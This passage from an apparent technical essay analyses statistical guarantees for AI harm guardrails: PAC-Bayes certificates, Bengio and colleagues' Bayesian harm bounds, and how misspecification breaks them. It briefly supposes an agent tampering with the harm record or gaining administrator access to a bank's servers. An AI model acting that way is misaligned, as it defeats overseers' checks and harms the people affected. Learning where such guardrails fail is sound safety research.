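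The square-root form is far too cautious here. A filter that passes harmful actions on 0.58% of proposals has a probability of about e^(−58) of passing none in 10,000, which is roughly how unlikely a clean log must be to offset the 50 nats and the 8.3 for confidence. For a harm rate of 5.4%, the probability is about e^(−555), far smaller than necessary. The square-root form relies on Pinsker's inequality, which is accurate only for rates near 50%, where counts fluctuate most. It therefore allows for much larger chance fluctuations than are plausible when harm is rare.

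The difference shrinks as the observed rate rises. These are the certificates for the same n, KL divergence and δ, using the improved constants for the square-root form and fixing λ at n for Catoni's exponential form:

| Observed rate | Square-root form | Binary-KL form | Exponential form, λ = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 0.58% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 41.6% |

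At an observed rate of 30%, a smaller λ would bring the exponential form down to 34.8%, but the designers would have had to choose that λ in advance.

Most of the 0.58% arises because the designers used the log to choose the posterior ρ. If they had fixed ρ before seeing the log and used it as the prior, the divergence would be zero and the binary-KL certificate would be 0.08%.

### From an absolute bound to a relative one

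All of these certificates are absolute. The designers can calculate every term on the right-hand side, and none of them involves a comparator. Misspecification raises R̂(ρ), so if every filter errs on 30% of the log, the certificate will be above 30%. Only an oracle bound shows how close a posterior comes to the best available, and Alquier derives such a bound from the empirical bound.

For a fixed λ, one posterior minimizes the right-hand side of the bound in the derivation. This is the *Gibbs posterior* ρ̂, which gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to π(h)e^(−λR̂(h)). The weights are the same as in the exponential-weights algorithm with learning rate η = λ/n, except that the prior supplies the starting weights. (If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the data and λ = n, Bayes' rule produces the same posterior, as Germain, Bach and colleagues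 (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, point out.)

Write c(ρ) for the margin (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/λ + λ/8n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every ρ,

R(ρ̂) ≤ R̂(ρ̂) + c(ρ̂) ≤ R̂(ρ) + c(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) + 2c(ρ).

The left-hand inequality is the empirical bound. The middle one holds because ρ̂ minimizes the sum of empirical risk and margin. The right-hand one comes from repeating the derivation with the sign of the gap reversed, which limits how far the empirical risk on the log can exceed the true risk. Each outer inequality fails with probability at most δ/2. The argument has the same structure as the proof for empirical risk minimization, and the guarantee is relative because R(ρ) is unknown.

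Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted filters and ρ puts all its weight on the best one. The designers can then work out the best λ in advance, and the margin 2c(ρ) becomes 2√(ln(2|H|/δ)/2n). With 10,000 records and 99% confidence, this margin is 4.9 percentage points, the same as the agnostic bound on excess risk for a finite class.

With an unequal prior, the comparator that gives the best guarantee may not be the hypothesis with the lowest risk. Suppose one filter has a risk of 1% but a prior share of e^(−1000), while another has a risk of 5% and a prior share of one in a thousand. On the same log, the margin relative to the better filter is about 45 percentage points even with the best λ, so the bound relative to that filter cannot guarantee a risk below about 46%. Relative to the worse filter, with a suitable λ, the bound guarantees a risk of at most 9.9%.

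The margin can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n under the *Bernstein condition*, which requires that any hypothesis with risk close to the comparator's also has similar losses to the comparator on most individual cases. The average squared difference between their losses must be at most a constant K times the hypothesis's excess risk. If K is at least 1/2, the Gibbs posterior's excess risk, averaged over possible logs, is then at most 4K ln|H|/n. With K = 1, 1,000 filters and 10,000 records, this is 0.28 points, compared with 1.9 points for the general bound on the same average. The condition always holds with K = 1 if the comparator never errs, but otherwise it is a further assumption about the distribution.

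Some statisticians objected that PAC-Bayes theory could do nothing that union bounds could not. Catoni replied, in a remark Alquier quotes, that some of the sharper bounds would be very hard to prove with union bounds alone. One of Catoni's techniques uses a prior proportional to π(h)e^(−βR(h)), which favours hypotheses with low true risk. The proof allows this prior because it does not depend on the sample. For a finite class under the Bernstein condition, and with a large enough sample, it replaces ln|H| with roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses nearly as good as the comparator. An empirical certificate cannot use this prior directly, because the true risks are unknown, but Catoni also found a way to bound the divergence from it using the data.

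### What the proof still assumes

The exponential-moment step requires independent records, or an inequality that replaces Hoeffding's for dependent data. Catoni's monograph allows each record to have its own distribution, in which case R is the average risk over those distributions. If proposals became harder to judge during the year the log covers, the certificate applies to the average risk for that year, not to the risk in December or the following year.

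The loss must be bounded, or large losses must at least be very rare. Germain and colleagues prove bounds for losses whose tails are about as light as those of a Gaussian or a gamma distribution. Financial damage may have much heavier tails. For losses that need only have a variance of at most κ, Alquier gives the margin

√(κ(1 + χ²(ρ‖π)) / nδ),

where χ² is another measure of how far the posterior is from the prior. It can be enormous. If ρ spreads its weight evenly over a thousandth of the prior, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats but 1 + χ² is 1,000. If ρ is concentrated enough in the same way to give a KL divergence of 50 nats, 1 + χ² is about 5 × 10^21. This margin also depends on 1/δ instead of its logarithm, so going from 95% to 99.99% confidence makes it 22 times as wide. Later work greatly improved the dependence on δ. Designers can avoid the problem by scoring every harmful action as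 1, but the certificate then limits how often harm occurs and not how bad it is.

Like the agnostic bounds, a PAC-Bayes certificate requires observed losses, here the loss of every hypothesis in the posterior on every record. This is easy for filters, because a reviewer's label of "harmful" or "harmless" on a record is enough to score every filter on it. It is harder for policies that choose actions, because the log contains only the outcomes of the actions the agent took.

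Finally, the prior must not depend on the sample, which rules out adjusting π by hand after looking at the log. Lamb and colleagues, who certify adjustments to pretrained language models, also require the pretrained model to be independent of the certification sample. If its developer had trained it on the same records, the certificate would not be valid.

Data can legitimately be used to choose the prior. Seeger split the sample, using one part to build the prior and the other to calculate the bound. In the example with no observed harm, the designers might use 5,000 records to find a good region of filters and centre the prior there. If this reduces the KL divergence from 50 nats to 5, the binary-KL certificate on the remaining 5,000 records is 0.26% instead of 0.58%, even though it uses half as many records. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed how to use the full sample for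 both the prior and the bound, provided that the prior is chosen by a *differentially private* method, meaning that changing one record can barely affect the outcome. The bound then has an extra term that depends on how strong the privacy is.

### Certifying the filter that is actually deployed

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the risk of a *Gibbs predictor*, a system that draws a new filter from ρ for every proposal. This risk is an average, so some filters can be much worse. If the average harm rate is at most 0.58%, up to a tenth of the posterior's weight can still be on filters with harm rates of 5.8% or more. An operator might also dislike a guardrail that could pass an action on one attempt and block it on the next.

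Alternatively, all the filters can vote, weighted by ρ. Whenever the majority passes a harmful action, filters with at least half the weight have passed it, so the vote's harm rate is at most twice the filters' average harm rate, or 1.16% in the example. Germain and colleagues note that the factor of two is sometimes reached. If the filters output probabilities of harm and the loss is squared error, the system can use the average of their outputs without any extra factor. Squared error is convex, so the loss of the average forecast is no greater than the average loss of the individual forecasts.

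The designers could also draw one filter from ρ and keep it. Alquier gives a bound for this case in which ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) for the chosen filter replaces the KL divergence, and the confidence level accounts for the randomness of both the draw and the log. Or they could start from the single filter they want to deploy and choose a posterior confined to a small neighbourhood of it. Catoni explains that filters drawn from such a posterior will mostly produce the same classifications as the original, except in doubtful cases.

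To certify a single filter h, the designers can use a *point mass*, a posterior that puts all its weight on h. The KL divergence is then ln(1/π(h)), which is finite only if the prior gives h a positive probability. A finite class of filters makes this possible, and rounding a neural network's weights to a limited set of values produces such a class. The designers still need a sensible way to distribute the prior over a huge number of networks.

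They can do this with code lengths. Suppose every filter has a binary description, and no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the shares 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior. A b-bit description adds b ln 2 nats to the bound's complexity term, so shorter descriptions give tighter certificates. The bound applies to the deployed filter itself, and no filter has to be drawn at random.

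A compressed file doesn't usually meet the condition on descriptions by itself, so the code must also record the file's length. In Lamb and colleagues' scheme, an 80-bit file takes 91 bits in total, or 63 nats. The 50 nats in the example are only 72 bits, or nine bytes, far too little to describe a large neural network from scratch. Lamb and colleagues therefore treat the pretrained model as part of the decoder that turns descriptions into filters. Since the developers fixed that model before collecting the certification sample, the description needs to include only the later adjustments, not the model's billions of weights.

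## What is left of a Bayesian harm bound when no hypothesis is true?

A bad prior makes a PAC-Bayes bound looser, but the bound still holds. The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues require more of the prior, because their proofs depend on the weight it gives to the true theory. A theory here is a complete probability model of the observations that also assigns a probability of harm to each action in its context. One bound covers i.i.d. data, and the other covers any data, including data produced by an agent's own actions.

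### The two bounds

The i.i.d. bound assumes a countable set of theories, each of which gives the observations a different distribution. If one of them is true and has positive prior weight, its posterior weight converges to 1 as observations accumulate, so from some point on it outweighs every other theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so for each proposed action the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate.

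Suppose the chosen theory has weight w and harm probability h, and the true theory has weight w* and harm probability h*. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of the two, so wh ≥ w*h*. Once the true theory has the largest weight, w ≤ w*, so h ≥ h* and the estimate is not too low. But the theorem does not give the number of records needed to reach that point, so designers cannot tell whether their log is long enough.

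The other bound avoids this problem by tracking the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, W = 1/w*. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average over all theories. The expected value of this factor is the sum of p(z) · m(z)/p(z) over the possible observations. The p(z) cancels, leaving a sum of m(z), which is at most 1. So W never rises on average, whatever has happened so far, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

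A non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value (Ville's inequality). Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had a better than 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, a trader could expect to profit by buying now and selling if it did, but nobody can expect to profit from a price that never rises on average. W starts at 1/π*, where π* is the true theory's prior weight, so the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δπ* with probability at least 1 − δ.

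The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α < δπ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set forever, so the estimate is never below the true harm probability for any action.

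Designers therefore need to know roughly how much prior weight the true theory has, not just that it has some. If they use code lengths as a prior and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, α must be below about 8 × 10^−33 for 99% confidence. A false theory under which every action is dangerous, with the same prior weight as the true theory, would then stay in the set until the data favoured the true theory by a factor of about 10^32. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems.

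This version also allows two theories to predict the same data, which matters if an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory might describe when harm occurs and another when the system records it. As long as the recording works, both fit equally well and no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

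### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game where realizability holds by construction. An agent chooses among ten arms, each described by ten visible random bits. A hidden ten-bit vector determines which of these features count toward the reward, which is the number of counted features the arm has plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, set near the average value of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden vectors.

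The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each blocked an action when its estimate of the harm probability exceeded a limit C. Two used the estimates from the two theorems. The third used the posterior average of the harm probabilities, and the fourth used the true probability, which would not be available in practice.

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths with a small C but many with C = 0.1, because individually acceptable risks add up. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, dies in 93% of episodes. The guardrail based on the bound for arbitrary data rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, which kept both deaths and rewards low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. guardrail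 was about as cautious as the one with a low α, even though the data in this game are not i.i.d.

The theorem guarantees 95% confidence here only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. For α above 1/1,024 it guarantees nothing. At these larger values the estimates were still at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires, but this came from the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. So even when one of the theories is true, the guardrail is hardly usable when α is small enough for the 95% guarantee, and when α is large enough to be usable, it tends to underestimate the harm probability of the actions that matter most.

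### Replacing the truth with the closest theory

Bengio and colleagues remark that their i.i.d. convergence result can be adapted to the case where no theory is true. The total posterior weight of the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth then converges to 1. This result is less reassuring about harm than about convergence.

Suppose each record contains a harmless bit, such as whether the request came in the morning, and whether harm occurred. In reality the bit is 1 with probability 0.8, harm has probability 0.01, and the two are independent. There are two theories:

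| | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability of harm | KL divergence of the truth from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.036 nats |
| Theory B | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.092 nats |

The posterior concentrates on theory A because A is closer to the truth, even though A understates harm a hundredfold. If the theories start with equal weight, the odds in favour of A after 10,000 records are typically around e^553. By then the log contains about 100 harms, and A predicted one. The odds still favour A because it lost about 362 nats on its harm forecasts, while B lost about 915 on the harmless bit.

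The guardrail's caution doesn't help. The i.i.d. rule multiplies B's harm probability by a weight of about e^−553, so it chooses A. The other rule drops B unless α is smaller than that weight. Even under misspecification, the proof of the i.i.d. bound still shows that the estimate is at least the harm probability of the theory with the largest weight. In this example, that probability is 0.01%.

The supermartingale argument also fails for the closest theory. The p(z) cancelled because the theory had generated the data. Each harm multiplies the odds against A by about 100, so if nearly all the weight is on B, the inverse of A's weight grows by an expected factor of 1.98 with each record, even though A is closer to the truth. A few early harms could push A's weight far below the limit that Ville's inequality sets for a true theory.

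If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and two theories, one giving heads a probability of p and the other 1 − p. The logarithm of the posterior odds is a random walk that makes ever larger swings in both directions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same situation with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After 10,000 tosses, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the odds favour one theory or the other by more than 2^200 to 1, although both are equally wrong. If these were harm probabilities, a guardrail could be practically certain that the risk was 20% in one month and 80% in another, when it was 50% throughout.

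If the log records harm, scoring only the harm forecasts solves the problem for theories A and B. B's forecasts are exactly right, and A loses 0.036 nats per record, so the posterior settles on B. This remedy can fail when no theory has the right harm rate. In the earlier example of folder deletions, the models predicted only harm, and the posterior still settled on 10% when the real rate was 30%.

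### What Bayesian prediction still guarantees

Suppose a system predicts each record with the posterior-weighted average of its theories. Its log loss on a record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For any sequence of data and every theory i, the system's total log loss is at most that of theory i plus ln(1/π(i)), where π(i) is the theory's prior weight.

The proof starts with the product of the probabilities that the system gave to the successive records. By Bayes' rule, this product is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that the theories gave to the whole sequence. The terms of this average are non-negative, so it is at least π(i) times the probability from theory i. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound. The proof does not assume that the data are i.i.d. or that any theory is true.

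This guarantee is relative but strong. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, the system's total log loss is at most 6.9 nats more than that of the best theory, however long it runs. By contrast, the regret bound for pass-or-block verdicts (186 extra errors in 10,000 rounds) grows with the number of rounds.

With theories A and B, the system's total loss is at most 0.69 nats above A's. This holds even while the system understates harm a hundredfold, because the loss combines the harm forecasts with the forecasts of the harmless bit. If the system scores only the harm forecasts, its total loss is at most 0.69 nats above B's. On average, the loss from a harm forecast of 0.1% or less is at least 0.014 nats above B's, so the system can be expected to make at most 49 forecasts that low.

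The same total appears in PAC-Bayes theory. For log loss with λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, which minimizes n times the average empirical loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. Germain and colleagues calculate this minimum. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior-weighted average of the theories gave to the data, which is the system's total log loss. If the records are i.i.d., the PAC-Bayes bound extends the guarantee from past records to new ones, again without requiring a true theory.

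The extension requires the log loss to be bounded, so no theory may give a possible outcome a probability too close to zero. If every probability is at least 0.0001, the loss lies between 0 and 9.2 nats. One of the bounds that Germain and colleagues give for λ = n then contains a constant of 42 nats, half the square of 9.2, which does not shrink with more data. This bound is vacuous because no loss can exceed 9.2 nats. Setting λ to √n makes the constant shrink as n grows, but the Bayesian posterior then no longer minimizes the bound. The minimizing posterior instead raises each theory's likelihood to the power 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records.

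### Why a good log loss can go with bad decisions

A guardrail must pass or block each action, so its error rate matters as well as its log loss. Whenever a Bayesian classifier gets a label wrong, it gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. The bound on total log loss therefore also limits the number of errors. Grünwald and Langford use this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* to show that if the best classifier has an error rate of μ, the Bayesian one has a long-run error rate of at most H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). If the best filter errs on 1% of proposals, this bound is 8.1%. If it errs on 20%, the bound is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

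They also show that the error rate can stay far above the best filter's forever. They turn each filter into a theory by assuming it errs with the same probability on every proposal. In their construction, one good filter errs on 20% of proposals and infinitely many bad ones err on 36%. Each bad filter in effect guesses independently on the 72% of proposals that are hard and is correct on the rest. None of the theories is true, because the bad filters' verdicts together contain information about the right answer that no single theory uses.

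A bad filter guesses correctly on every hard proposal in a log of n records with probability about 2^(−0.72n), so one of the first 2^(0.72n) or so bad filters probably has a perfect record. If the prior gives the k-th filter a weight only slightly below 1/k, this lucky filter has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.72n). The good filter errs on a fifth of the log, which lowers its log-likelihood by H(0.2) = 0.722 bits per record. For large enough n, the lucky filter therefore has more posterior weight than the good one, but it still errs on 36% of new proposals. As the log grows, another lucky filter further down the list replaces it, and the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays near 36%, even if the good filter starts with almost all of the prior weight.

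The PAC-Bayes bound for single filters handles the same case correctly. The lucky filter's handicap is about 0.5n nats, so its margin is about √(0.5n/2n) = 0.5. Its certificate is therefore about 50% despite its perfect record, while the good filter's certificate approaches 20%. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing the filter with the lowest such bound leads to the best error rate for any prior that gives every filter some weight, if δ shrinks as 1/n. Both methods use the same prior and log, but the PAC-Bayes bound applies directly to the error rate.

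The counterexample requires a class of infinite VC dimension. If the class is finite or has finite VC dimension, the Bayesian posterior eventually finds the best classifier. But this can take a long time, as Grünwald and van Ommen found in simulations of linear regression, where each theory models a number as a weighted sum of features plus Gaussian noise. The true relationship used four features, while the theories could use up to 50 in some simulations and up to 100 in others. In one version, one of the theories was true. In the other, about half the records were zero in every feature and in the outcome, and the rest had twice the noise, which kept the overall variance the same. The theories were then wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere, and the class still contained the best possible prediction rule.

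Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the squared error was about three times the optimum until the sample reached about 100 records, and the posterior implied higher accuracy than it had. Recovery took longer with 100 candidate features than with 50, though the extra features did no harm when the model was correct. Removing the records at zero fixes the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the design as "evilly chosen" and say it is still unclear how often such failures occur in real data.

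The Bayesian mixture's log loss was excellent throughout. By about 90 records, it had beaten the best single theory by so much that the probability of this under its own assumptions was below e^−30. The mixture predicted the records at zero with very little variance and gained more there than it lost through poor predictions elsewhere. For a single linear theory, a log loss close to the best implies a squared error close to the best. This does not hold for a mixture, whose predictions can differ from those of every theory in it, so its log loss can be good even when many of its predictions are bad.

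### Repairs

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered* posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1 so that the data count for less. Their method, SafeBayes, tries 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the log in order and predicts each record with a theory drawn at random from the tempered posterior given the earlier records. It then picks the value with the lowest total expected log loss. A single randomly drawn theory cannot benefit from averaging several theories' predictions, so a low total means that the posterior favours theories that are good individually. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods did not work. With the misspecified model, SafeBayes needed about twice as many records as with the correct one, as one would expect if half of the records contain almost no information.

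Tempering helps the posterior find the closest theory, but in the two-theory example the closest theory, A, is the problem. With η = 0.4, the odds in favour of A after 10,000 records are around e^221 instead of e^553. Even the power of 0.01 from the PAC-Bayes bound leaves A with 99.6% of the weight. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews tempering and methods that change which theory the posterior settles on by replacing the log loss with another loss. Scoring only the harm forecasts is one such method. Jewson warns that the scale of a new loss is arbitrary but determines how concentrated the posterior is, so the designers have to calibrate it.

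Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that it is a mistake to settle on a single theory. The Bayesian posterior minimizes a bound on the average log loss of individual theories. By Jensen's inequality, this average is never below the log loss of the theories' averaged prediction, and it can be much higher. Putting all the weight on one theory always minimizes the average loss, even though a mixture may predict better than any single theory. Masegosa therefore subtracts a term for the diversity of the theories' predictions, which gives a tighter bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Minimizing this bound keeps weight on several theories if their disagreement improves that prediction.

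In experiments with small neural networks on two image datasets, the tighter bounds generally led to better predictions, most clearly for ensembles, which average a handful of networks. In one classification task, however, the methods based on a continuous posterior did no better than a single network. The new bound also contains a term that depends on the unknown distribution. Designers can still minimize the bound, because this term does not affect which posterior is best, but they cannot calculate the bound's value and so do not get a certificate.

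*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif et al., 2025) drops the approximation and scores the averaged prediction directly. The posterior minimizes this score plus a penalty for KL divergence from the prior. The score can be log loss or any other *proper* scoring rule, meaning one that gives the true probabilities the best expected score. If one of the models is true, the posterior concentrates on it. Otherwise it generally converges to the mixture of models that predicts best, and stays spread out however much data arrives. In the folder-deletion example, it would put 29% of its weight on the model with a harm rate of 80% and the rest on the model with a rate of 10%, which gives the real rate of 30%.

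These posteriors are harder to compute because they have no simple rule for updating when a new record arrives and no explicit formula for their density. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, so standard sampling methods can sample from it.

The limiting weights for theories A and B can be worked out for each method. The harm estimate in this table is the weighted average of the two theories' harm probabilities, and the real one is 1%:

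| Method | Weight on B in the limit | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, tempered by a fixed power or not | 0 | 0.01% |
| Masegosa's bound, simpler diversity term | 0.06% | 0.011% |
| Masegosa's bound, tighter diversity term | 9% | 0.10% |
| Predictively oriented posterior, log loss on whole records | 19% | 0.20% |
| Bayesian posterior, log loss on harm alone | 100% | 1% |

The predictively oriented posterior reduces the error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 5. It cannot do better because more weight on B would make the forecasts of the harmless bit worse. But B now keeps substantial weight, so a guardrail that used the highest harm probability among theories with, say, at least 5% of the weight would use the correct 1%. No theorem guarantees this in general, and no mixture can help if every theory's harm probability is too low.

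### Does misspecification void the guarantee?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an AI safety forum, argues that "misspecification voids the guarantee entirely" and leaves no approximate version. This is correct about the theorems as Bengio and colleagues state them. The two-theory example supports it, because lowering A's harm probability further and making B worse at predicting the bit would make the understatement arbitrarily large.

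The bound for arbitrary data tolerates errors in a theory, but only if they are very small or the log is short. Suppose one theory is accurate enough that on every record, whatever came before, the true probability of each outcome is at most 1.001 times the probability the theory gives it. The true probability of any log of n records is then at most 1.001^n times the theory's. If the theory were true, the guardrail would drop it from its set of theories within n records with probability at most δ, so in the real world it does so with probability at most 1.001^n δ. As long as the theory stays in the set, the guardrail's estimate is at least the theory's harm probability. If the theory's harm probabilities are equally accurate, the true harm probability is then at most 1.001 times the estimate. The factor 1.001^n is about 2.7 for 1,000 records but about 22,000 for 10,000, so for the longer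 log the designers would need a far smaller δ and a far more cautious guardrail.

The critique also argues that the guarantee is circular. To know that the class contains the true theory, designers would have to check that the system's world model is adequate in every respect that matters for harm, and after that they would hardly need the guarantee. This is a good objection to any attempt to confirm realizability in advance for a system that acts in the open world. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax the premise by using theories that explain only part of the data, but they don't yet have a bound for such theories. The critique considers the mathematical gap tractable in principle and cites existing work on Bayesian inference under misspecification. According to Jewson, much of that work concerns convergence to the closest theory, which is the source of the problem with A and B.

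The objection is weaker against guarantees that do not assume realizability, such as the bound on total log loss and the PAC-Bayes certificates. Designers can also find out that a theory is false without knowing the true one. Theory A predicted one harm in 10,000 records and the log contained about 100 harms, so counting them is enough to reject the theory. In the regression experiments, the mixture's implausibly good log loss was a similar warning. These checks detect only errors that show up in the log, so they will miss a theory's errors about a kind of action that the agent has never tried.

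## How much harm can a small prediction error hide?

The guarantees that still hold when the model is misspecified limit a total or average loss, but a guardrail depends on the probability that the specific action it is evaluating will cause harm. A forecaster with a very small loss can be badly wrong about that probability, especially when harm is rare.

### A small log loss and a large error about harm

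Suppose a model forecasts everything that might follow an action, and the KL divergence of the truth from its forecast is at most ε nats. To turn this into a statement about harm, sort the possible outcomes into two bins, those with harm and those without. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so the true probability of harm p and the model's probability q satisfy

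kl(p‖q) ≤ ε,

where kl is the divergence between two biased coins from the PAC-Bayes bounds. The step works for any event, and *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) uses it in that general form.

If q is small and the true probability is c times as high, the left-hand side is about q(c ln c − c + 1). This is proportional to q, so a model that gives harm a very low probability can understate it by a large factor with almost no increase in log loss. If q is one in a million and ε is 0.01, p can be as high as 0.16%, nearly 1,600 times the forecast. To guarantee that p is at most twice q, the designers would need an ε below 0.0000004.

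| Forecast q | Highest p if ε = 0.01 | Highest p if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 0.027% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 0.0038% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.079% | 0.0012% |

When ε is 0.01, lowering the forecast from one in a million to one in a billion only halves the highest possible harm rate. So a very low forecast is not very reassuring unless the designers also know that ε is tiny.

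This kind of error can take many cases to detect. Suppose the forecast probability of harm is one in a million and the real rate is 0.16%. Each harmless case is slightly more probable under the forecast than under the real rate, so it is weak evidence for the forecast. Evidence against the forecast comes only with the first harm, which takes about 640 cases on average.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Log loss controls the divergence of the truth from the model, which is infinite if the model rules out a harm that can happen. The divergence of the model from the truth can be below 0.01 nats even if the model gives zero probability to a harm whose real probability is 0.99%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a related fact, that two distributions can both be very close to a third while the divergence between them is infinite.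 Designers could miss this problem when they replace an accurate but slow model with a faster copy. If harm has a probability of 0.5% and the slow model forecasts exactly that, but the copy gives it zero probability, the copy's divergence from the slow model is only 0.005 nats, while the truth's divergence from the copy is infinite.

All this assumes that the designers know ε, but they can't calculate it from the log loss alone. A model's expected log loss is ε plus the entropy of the truth, which is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have because outcomes are partly random, and nobody knows that entropy. Suppose a model forecasts a 1% chance of harm for every action and has an average log loss of 0.056 nats. If every action really has a 1% chance of harm, the model is perfect. If instead one action in a hundred is certain to do harm and the others are harmless, the average log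 loss is the same, but all of it is error, with 4.6 nats on each harmful action. The designers can't distinguish these two cases from any log if no description ever repeats and nothing in the descriptions indicates which actions are harmful.

The entropy cancels when designers subtract one model's log loss from another's, so they can tell which model is closer to the truth but not how close either is. Because entropy is never negative, the log loss is an upper bound on ε, but when outcomes are noisy this bound is far too high to be useful for assessing one-in-a-million harms.

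### One disaster within the regret budget

A Bayesian mixture's total log loss is guaranteed to exceed any theory's by at most the logarithm of one over that theory's prior weight. This guarantee allows the same kind of error on a single occasion. For a theory with a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats. That averages 0.000014 nats per action over a million actions, but the whole excess can fall on one action. If the mixture gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, the theory gives it one half, and the disaster happens, the mixture loses 13.1 nats more than the theory. That is within the bound, yet a guardrail could have passed an action that was as likely as not to end in disaster.

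This requires a theory that agrees with the others until the disaster and then turns out to be right. Such theories are easy to construct. Cohen and colleagues take any program that makes predictions and add a condition, so that its predictions change only after some event first occurs. The event might be the agent getting administrator access to a bank's servers. If the addition takes 20 bits and the prior depends on code length, the new theory has about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change this ratio. Even after long experience, fairly simple events are still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity.

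After the disaster, Bayes' rule raises the theory's weight from one in a million to about one half. The mixture's forecast for the next action of this kind is then at least 25%, and less than 0.7 nats of the allowance remain. The guarantee therefore limits repeated surprises of the same kind, which helps if the harm is a lost file but not if nobody can recover from the first disaster. The more cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues, which takes the highest harm probability among all theories with enough weight, would have blocked the action, but only with an α below about one in a million.

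### Averages and single actions

Certificates limit only the average rate of harm, so under a certified rate of 0.1%, one action in a thousand may always do harm. A small average log loss can also hide actions that are certain to do harm. If a model gives every action a one-in-a-million chance of harm and its average log loss is 0.01 nats, one action in 1,380 may be certain to do harm, because the loss on each such action is 13.8 nats.

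A bound on average harm also limits how often each kind of action does harm. The limit for one kind is the average bound divided by that kind's share of all proposals. If average harm is at most 0.1%, a kind of action that makes up a tenth of all proposals does harm at most 1% of the time.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients on average but wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee that holds for people with exactly their characteristics. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee this only if its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every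 set of characteristics that has zero probability of recurring exactly. No sample, however large, can rule out a sudden change in how patients respond at exactly those characteristics.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients automatically meet it, because even if every error fell in one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 5%. But these ranges are usually much wider than ranges that are right for 95% of all patients. The main theorem shows that no method can do much better unless it limits which groups count. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still treats these results as fundamental limits, and describes the research that followed them as a search for weaker guarantees.

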